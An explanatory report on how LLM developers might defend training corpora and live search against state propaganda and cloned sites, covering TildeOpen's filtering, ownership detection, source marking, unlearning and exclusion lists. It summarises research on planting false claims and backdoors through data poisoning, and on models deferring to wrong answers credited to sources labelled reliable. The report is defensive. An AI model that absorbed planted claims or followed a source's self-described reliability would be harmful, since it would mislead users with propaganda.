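A developer can discard every page from a list of blocked domains. The best-documented use of this defence against propaganda is in TildeOpen, a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages made by the Latvian company Tilde. Its developers write in *TildeOpen LLM* that they knew of no earlier model trained on data filtered in this way to remove Russian state propaganda.

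The developers discarded pages from blacklisted domains in every language, using both public lists and their own. The lists covered the Pravda network, Russian outlets under EU sanctions, and sites that Latvia's media regulator had restricted. The remaining Russian text still contained anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian propaganda, so the developers sorted it into 200 clusters with latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that identifies topics from words that often occur together. They then deleted the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues, about 5% of the Russian documents. If these were of average length, they contained about 4 billion tokens, compared with the 77.5 billion tokens of Russian text in the final corpus.

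This filter removes documents based on their subject, regardless of the views they express. It would delete a state broadcaster's report on the war in Ukraine, but also an exiled Russian journalist's report and a lot of ordinary writing about history. The developers defend the filter by arguing that publicly opposing the war can bring up to 15 years in prison under Russian law, so Russian text on the subject is disproportionately likely to support the government. They concede that they may have lost social and cultural nuance, for example from forums.

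They applied the topic filter only to Russian, arguing that the other languages in their corpus come from places where people can express a range of views. That is more true of some languages than others. For example, Li and colleagues report that state media supply 7.0% of web pages in Latin-script Serbian, and that 95.5% of those pages come from outlets under editorial control.

It is unclear whether the filtering changed TildeOpen's output about the war. The developers could not afford to train a second model without the filter, and they ran no tests for political bias. They warn that the model may still reproduce Russian propaganda.

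Lists also go out of date as operators change domains. Analysts found 12 domains hosting sites identical to RT's, according to PolitiFact, and one analyst compared tracking such sites to "digital Whac-a-Mole". CopyCop's operators registered 120 new sites within days of the network being exposed.

Excluding official state media would remove little of the training data in English but much more of it in some smaller languages. The table uses Li and colleagues' figures, and its last column is the product of the two before it.

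| Language | Pages from state media | Share of those from controlled outlets | Pages lost by excluding controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| English (2025) | 0.19% | 93% | 0.2% |

State outlets also publish weather reports, sports results and other ordinary prose, so a developer who deleted a tenth of all Uyghur pages might get a model that is less biased but worse at Uyghur.

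### Counting a hundred clones as one source

Suppose a hundred cloned sites carry a false claim and three independent newspapers deny it. Counting pages would show a large majority for the claim. A developer who knows that the clones have a single owner could instead count them as one source against three, or limit how many pages any owner contributes to the corpus. This could have a large effect on content farms, since a few hundred publishers run most of the French sites on Jean-Marc Manach's list.

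Investigators can look for common ownership with tools such as the Information Laundromat, a free program that the Alliance for Securing Democracy built with the University of Amsterdam and ISD (Alliance for Securing Democracy, *New Information Laundromat tool used to analyze how RT.com skirts sanctions*). It can search for copies of a passage and compare the technical traces that sites leave. According to Bellingcat's *The Information Laundromat*, these traces include analytics accounts, security certificates and IP addresses, and the tool ranks each match by the strength of the evidence. A shared analytics account is good evidence of a common operator, but a shared IP address is weaker evidence because a hosting company may put thousands of unrelated sites at the same address.

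ISD's *Information Laundromat tool detects banned Russian propaganda across hundreds of websites* (2024) describes findings from the tool. In one case reported by PolitiFact, Little Rock AR News and Albuquerque Breaking News had republished the same RT story. Analysts used the sites' registration details to find a wider network of fake local news sites. In Qurium's *Under the hood of a Doppelgänger*, investigators used security certificates to trace clones of German newspapers on many domains to a handful of hosting locations.

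The published recipes for Olmo 3, FineWeb and TildeOpen include no step of this kind. Adding one would require collecting analytics codes from each page's source code before extraction software discards them. An operator can also avoid detection by opening a separate analytics account for every site, though this makes a large network more expensive to run.

Mistakes in matching sites would hurt legitimate publishers. The tool's page, *The Information Laundromat*, warns of both false positives and false negatives. Even a correct match can mislead, since a company that owns fifty local newspapers may use one analytics account for all of them, although each has its own reporters. Newspapers with different owners may also rely on a single source when they print the same Associated Press story. In such cases, limiting an owner's weight in the training data would do less damage than deleting its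 pages.

### Grouping by meaning and comparing crawls

Grouping documents by meaning can find reworded copies, and it can also show which subjects only one side writes about. Li and colleagues extracted factual statements from 269,001 Russian and Ukrainian state-media articles and clustered them by meaning. Of the 1,476 topics in the English articles, more than 1,100 contained statements only from Russian outlets, largely because Russia's outlets had published about 50 times as many English articles as Ukraine's. A developer could still apply the same method to a whole corpus to find topics on which nearly all the text comes from one owner, since those are likely data voids.

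Deleting documents because they are close in meaning is riskier. Li and colleagues extracted a Russian statement that "the Crimea peninsula rejoined Russia" and a Ukrainian one that "Russia annexed Ukraine's Crimea peninsula". The two describe the same event in similar words, and if software kept one of them at random, chance would decide which side's account stayed in the training data.

Comparing successive crawls can reveal sites that grow suspiciously fast. The English-language Pravda site's presence in Common Crawl grew about a thousandfold in a year. Few legitimate sites grow that fast, so a developer could hold back such a domain until someone has reviewed it. Comparing Wikipedia snapshots would also reveal many malicious edits, because text that an editor removed soon after one snapshot would be missing from the next.

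Holding back pages from fast-growing new sites would also delay the use of legitimate ones. A new local newspaper, or a site that volunteers set up after an earthquake, can grow as fast as a clone. Without its pages, models would have even less reliable text about recent events, which are already easy to lie about. The check would also miss an operator who registers domains years in advance.

### Searching a corpus before training on it

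Developers can also make a corpus searchable before they use it. Altemir Marinas and colleagues indexed 1.5 terabytes of German, French, Italian and Swiss German web text. Their index stores each page's address and several versions of its text, so an auditor can search for an exact phrase or for variants with different spellings or word endings. Most searches took milliseconds, and none took more than two seconds.

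Building the index takes more time and storage. Indexing the 634-gigabyte German portion took nearly eight hours. In a test on one English crawl, 363 gigabytes of data produced an index of about 600 gigabytes. These are small amounts of time and storage for a company that can spend weeks pretraining a model on thousands of processors.

An auditor still has to know what to search for. Li and colleagues' dataset helps by labelling 118 million state-media articles by country and degree of government control. To build it, they had a language model suggest web addresses for outlets in a database of state media, then checked each address by hand. The dataset covers official outlets, so an auditor who used it alone would miss covert ones such as CopyCop's. It also relies on current addresses, so it may miss older pages from outlets that have since moved.

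### Marking text with its source

A less drastic defence than deleting pages is to put each page's source at the top of its text during training. If the model learns that text from some sites usually agrees with the rest of the corpus, it might learn more from those sites.

In 2024, Allen-Zhu and Li tested a simple form of this by measuring how many bits of information per parameter a model stored from biographies of invented people. Models trained on each fact 100 times, with no other text in the corpus, stored about one bit per parameter. They then made these biographies an eighth of the corpus and filled the rest with "junk" biographies of another 100 million invented people. Few of those people appeared in training even once, so the model could learn almost nothing about them. Its capacity for the facts in the original biographies fell by a factor of 20.

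Putting the same special token before every useful biography cut this loss to a factor of two. With the token and 300 encounters per fact, the model stored as much as it did with 100 encounters per fact and no junk. It had apparently learned, without explicit instruction, that the text after the token was worth storing.

The paper's abstract describes this as a result about domain names such as wikipedia.org, but the experiment used a single token that perfectly separated useful text from junk, which real domain names rarely do. The experiment shows that a marker can help a model store more facts. It did not test whether a marker can help a model reject false claims, because the junk was irrelevant rather than false.

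Another of their results is closer to the case of cloned sites. When the junk covered only 1,000 people, so their details recurred constantly, it did not reduce the model's capacity for other facts. A network of cloned sites that repeats a few claims thousands of times is therefore unlikely to crowd out much other knowledge, though the model may still learn the claims.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested more directly whether a model can learn which text is reliable. They fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on statements that linked made-up aliases to famous people, such as "xyz" to Cleopatra. Each statement began with one of two random strings. Statements with one string always agreed with questions and answers elsewhere in the data, and statements with the other never did. They then trained the model on new statements, some beginning with each string. When answering questions,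 the model relied more on the new statements with the previously reliable string, although nothing else in the new data indicated which to trust.

The difference was small, but it first appeared at about 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. It disappeared when the alias came after the famous name. Web pages present facts in different orders, so the effect may be weaker in ordinary pretraining.

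Gao, Wettig and colleagues tested source marking on real web text in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025). They put each page's domain name before its text for the first 90% of training and left the names out for the last 10%, so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average benchmark score of an ordinary one trained on 240 billion.

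The model had also learned differences between sites. When the researchers put the address of a trivia site before common-sense questions, the model answered 60.9% correctly, compared with 53.6% after the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Scrambled addresses worked too, which suggests that the marker's main role is to identify which pages belong together.

On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the model trained with domain names scored 38.5, while the model trained without them scored 35.2. This is weak evidence that domain names help a model resist false claims, because an ordinary model trained on more data scored 37.8 and the researchers trained each model only once.

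Later work supports the gain in efficiency. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that a model trained with full web addresses needed only 60 billion tokens to match one trained on 100 billion without them, while labels for quality or topic made no noticeable difference. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), the domain name alone helped less than the full address. The rest of an address often describes the page's subject, so some of the benefit is probably unrelated to which sites are reliable. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports a drawback: in experiments with artificial languages, models trained with source information were worse at identifying the kind of text they were given when the prompt was short.

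The domain name may be the wrong marker for cloned sites, because each clone has its own domain with too little history for the model to learn much about it. Since scrambled addresses worked as markers, a developer could instead mark pages with a code for their owner, so that all of an owner's clones shared one reputation. Even then, an operator such as CopyCop might earn a good reputation from its reworded real news.

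### Finding and correcting planted claims

After training, a developer can test a model for planted claims by asking about them with web search turned off, but testers have to think of the claims first. Reading the model's internal activations can't replace this questioning, at least for fabricated news, because Slocum and colleagues' classifiers missed every implanted falsehood about recent events.

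A developer who finds a planted claim may be able to remove it without the full retraining that Graf and colleagues warn of. Ordinary instruction tuning removed most of the planted preference in Graf and colleagues' larger models, and training on correct statements almost completely reversed false claims about capitals in Tian and Rizoiu's experiments.

Such corrections take work. Each covers only the claims its writers know about, and a true claim presumably needs as many varied documents as a false one to change how a model reasons. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents per claim. At that rate, correcting a thousand claims would take 40 million documents, though far fewer might be enough.

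Editing methods are meant to save work by directly changing selected weights to alter one fact. Slocum and colleagues also tried to implant false claims this way and found that the claims did not take hold deeply. A correction made by editing might have the same weakness, changing the answer to a direct question but not to related ones.

Unlearning is meant to make a model behave as if it had never trained on certain documents, without retraining it from scratch. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested several unlearning methods on language models and image classifiers, and found that they failed to remove the effects of various kinds of poison, even with a relatively large computing budget. *MUBox* (2025) reports more mixed results for image classifiers, which depended on the attack and the amount of poison. One method kept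 the classifier accurate when unlearning 2,500 mislabelled images but not 5,000. These tests assumed that the developer knew exactly which images were poisoned.

Even retraining can fail if the developer identifies only some of the poisoned data, because the rest will poison the new model as well, as Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion*. Suppose an operator has 1,000 poisoned documents in a corpus and the developer finds 700 of them. The remaining 300 are more than the 250 that planted a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Since full retraining can be unnecessary or insufficient, further training on correct text looks like the better first step for a false claim that the developer has already identified.

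### Exclusion lists and labels in live search

Exclusion lists are easier to use in live search, because changes take effect as soon as the search system applies them. GDI tested a list of 191 sites on Claude. The list reduced the number of answers with those sites in their search results from 30 of 34 to one. But the answers agreed with the false claims about as often in both conditions, 10 of 34 in one and 13 of 34 in the other. The test is too small to rule out a benefit, but it shows that a model can still agree with a false claim after the sites are removed, since it may find the claim elsewhere or accept it from the wording of the question.

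Search software could also fetch documents from several sides of a dispute. Li and colleagues tested this with 720 questions about disputed territories. Four models answered more consistently across languages when they read state media from every country claiming a territory than when they read only state media from the country associated with the question's language. However, their English answers agreed with Wikipedia least often when they read media from every claimant, which suggests that balancing propaganda from opposing governments is a poor substitute for using a reliable source.

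Labels that describe a source's reliability might help if models used them sensibly. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) examines how much models change their answers when a user attributes a claim to a named source. The models responded slightly more to a source's popularity than to its reliability. Newer models were better at judging whether claims were true, but no better at judging sources. When asked to rate each source first, the models followed their ratings fairly well. The main problem was that the ratings were inaccurate, which suggests that giving models more accurate ratings from an outside source could improve their answers.

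But some models follow any rating they receive. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), researchers attributed a wrong answer to a source and told the model how often that source was right. Google's Gemma went along with the wrong answer 1.3% of the time when the source was described as 20% reliable, and 58.6% of the time when it was described as 90% reliable. Claude's rate rose from 2.6% to 20.3%, while GPT and Qwen models hardly responded to the number. The rating therefore has to come from the search system, since a propaganda site could easily describe itself as reliable.

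Labelling only some pages could also backfire. Schuster and colleagues found that all 13 models they tested preferred information with a named source over information marked as having no source, even when the named source was an unknown social media user.

Asking a model to assess the documents has so far achieved little. *ConflictScore* (2026) describes a preliminary test in which a model rated the trustworthiness of retrieved documents before revising its answers to TruthfulQA. Its score rose only from 85.03 to 85.19. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, on which good sources are plentiful, so the result is weak evidence about data voids.

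### Spam rules and reliable pages

Search engines can act against cloned and spun sites before a chatbot fetches anything from them. Google's spam policy against "scaled content abuse", the mass production of pages mainly to manipulate search rankings, fits these sites well. Since 2024 it has explicitly covered scraped text that software has translated or reworded with synonyms, and groups of sites set up to hide the scale of the content.

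Google's rule is harder to enforce, partly because it depends on the publisher's purpose. More than a year after Google introduced it, Google Discover was still recommending many AI-generated sites. A penalty from Google also has no direct effect on Common Crawl, which can keep collecting a site that no longer appears in search results.

Publishing reliable text is the only defence here that adds information instead of removing it. It should work best where little text exists, because a few good pages can change both search results and the balance of text in a corpus. A local newspaper that reported who actually controls the village of Volnoye would give chatbots something to find besides Russian announcements.

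A page correcting a false story should state what happened instead of reprinting the story under a warning. Such warnings did little good in Slocum and colleagues' experiments. The page should also be in the language of the people who will ask a model about the story, since a correction in English may do little for someone who asks in Armenian.

Reliable publishers can protect their work by blocking AI crawlers, but propaganda then makes up a larger share of the training data. Publishers can reasonably object to giving away their journalism to fix a problem they did not cause, so developers may have to pay for access.

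### Who decides, and who can check

Any exclusion list gives somebody the power to decide which sources a model learns from, and even careful classifications can change abruptly. In 2025, the database that Li and colleagues used reclassified the US agency that runs Voice of America from independent to controlled. A developer who excluded all controlled outlets under the new labels would delete about 9.2 million English pages from American state media, more than the 8.26 million from Russian outlets. The same rule would have deleted none of the American pages under the previous year's labels.

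TildeOpen's developers avoid some of this problem by relying partly on the law. They describe excluding sanctioned outlets as a legal obligation rather than an editorial choice, citing EU regulations from 2022 and a court ruling that upheld the ban on RT. An advantage of using sanctions is that the list is public and an outlet can challenge its inclusion in court, as RT France did. But the regulations ban broadcasting and distributing the outlets' content, and whether they also forbid training a model on it is less clear than the developers suggest. The developers also deleted Russian documents about history or LGBT issues, which no law required.

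The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training data and to have a policy for respecting copyright holders who opt out. The accompanying code of practice also directs developers to exclude websites known for infringing copyright. This could exclude some cloned sites that copy newspapers, but only on copyright grounds, since none of these provisions requires developers to remove false claims.

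The published summaries are mostly too vague for outsiders to check what developers have filtered. Larger companies may exclude propaganda sites without saying so, or may not exclude them at all. A company that did not want to release its corpus could let independent auditors search an index of it and count the pages from a given list of domains. The auditors could also check whether the company's filters had removed legitimate newspapers, or most of the text in a small language.
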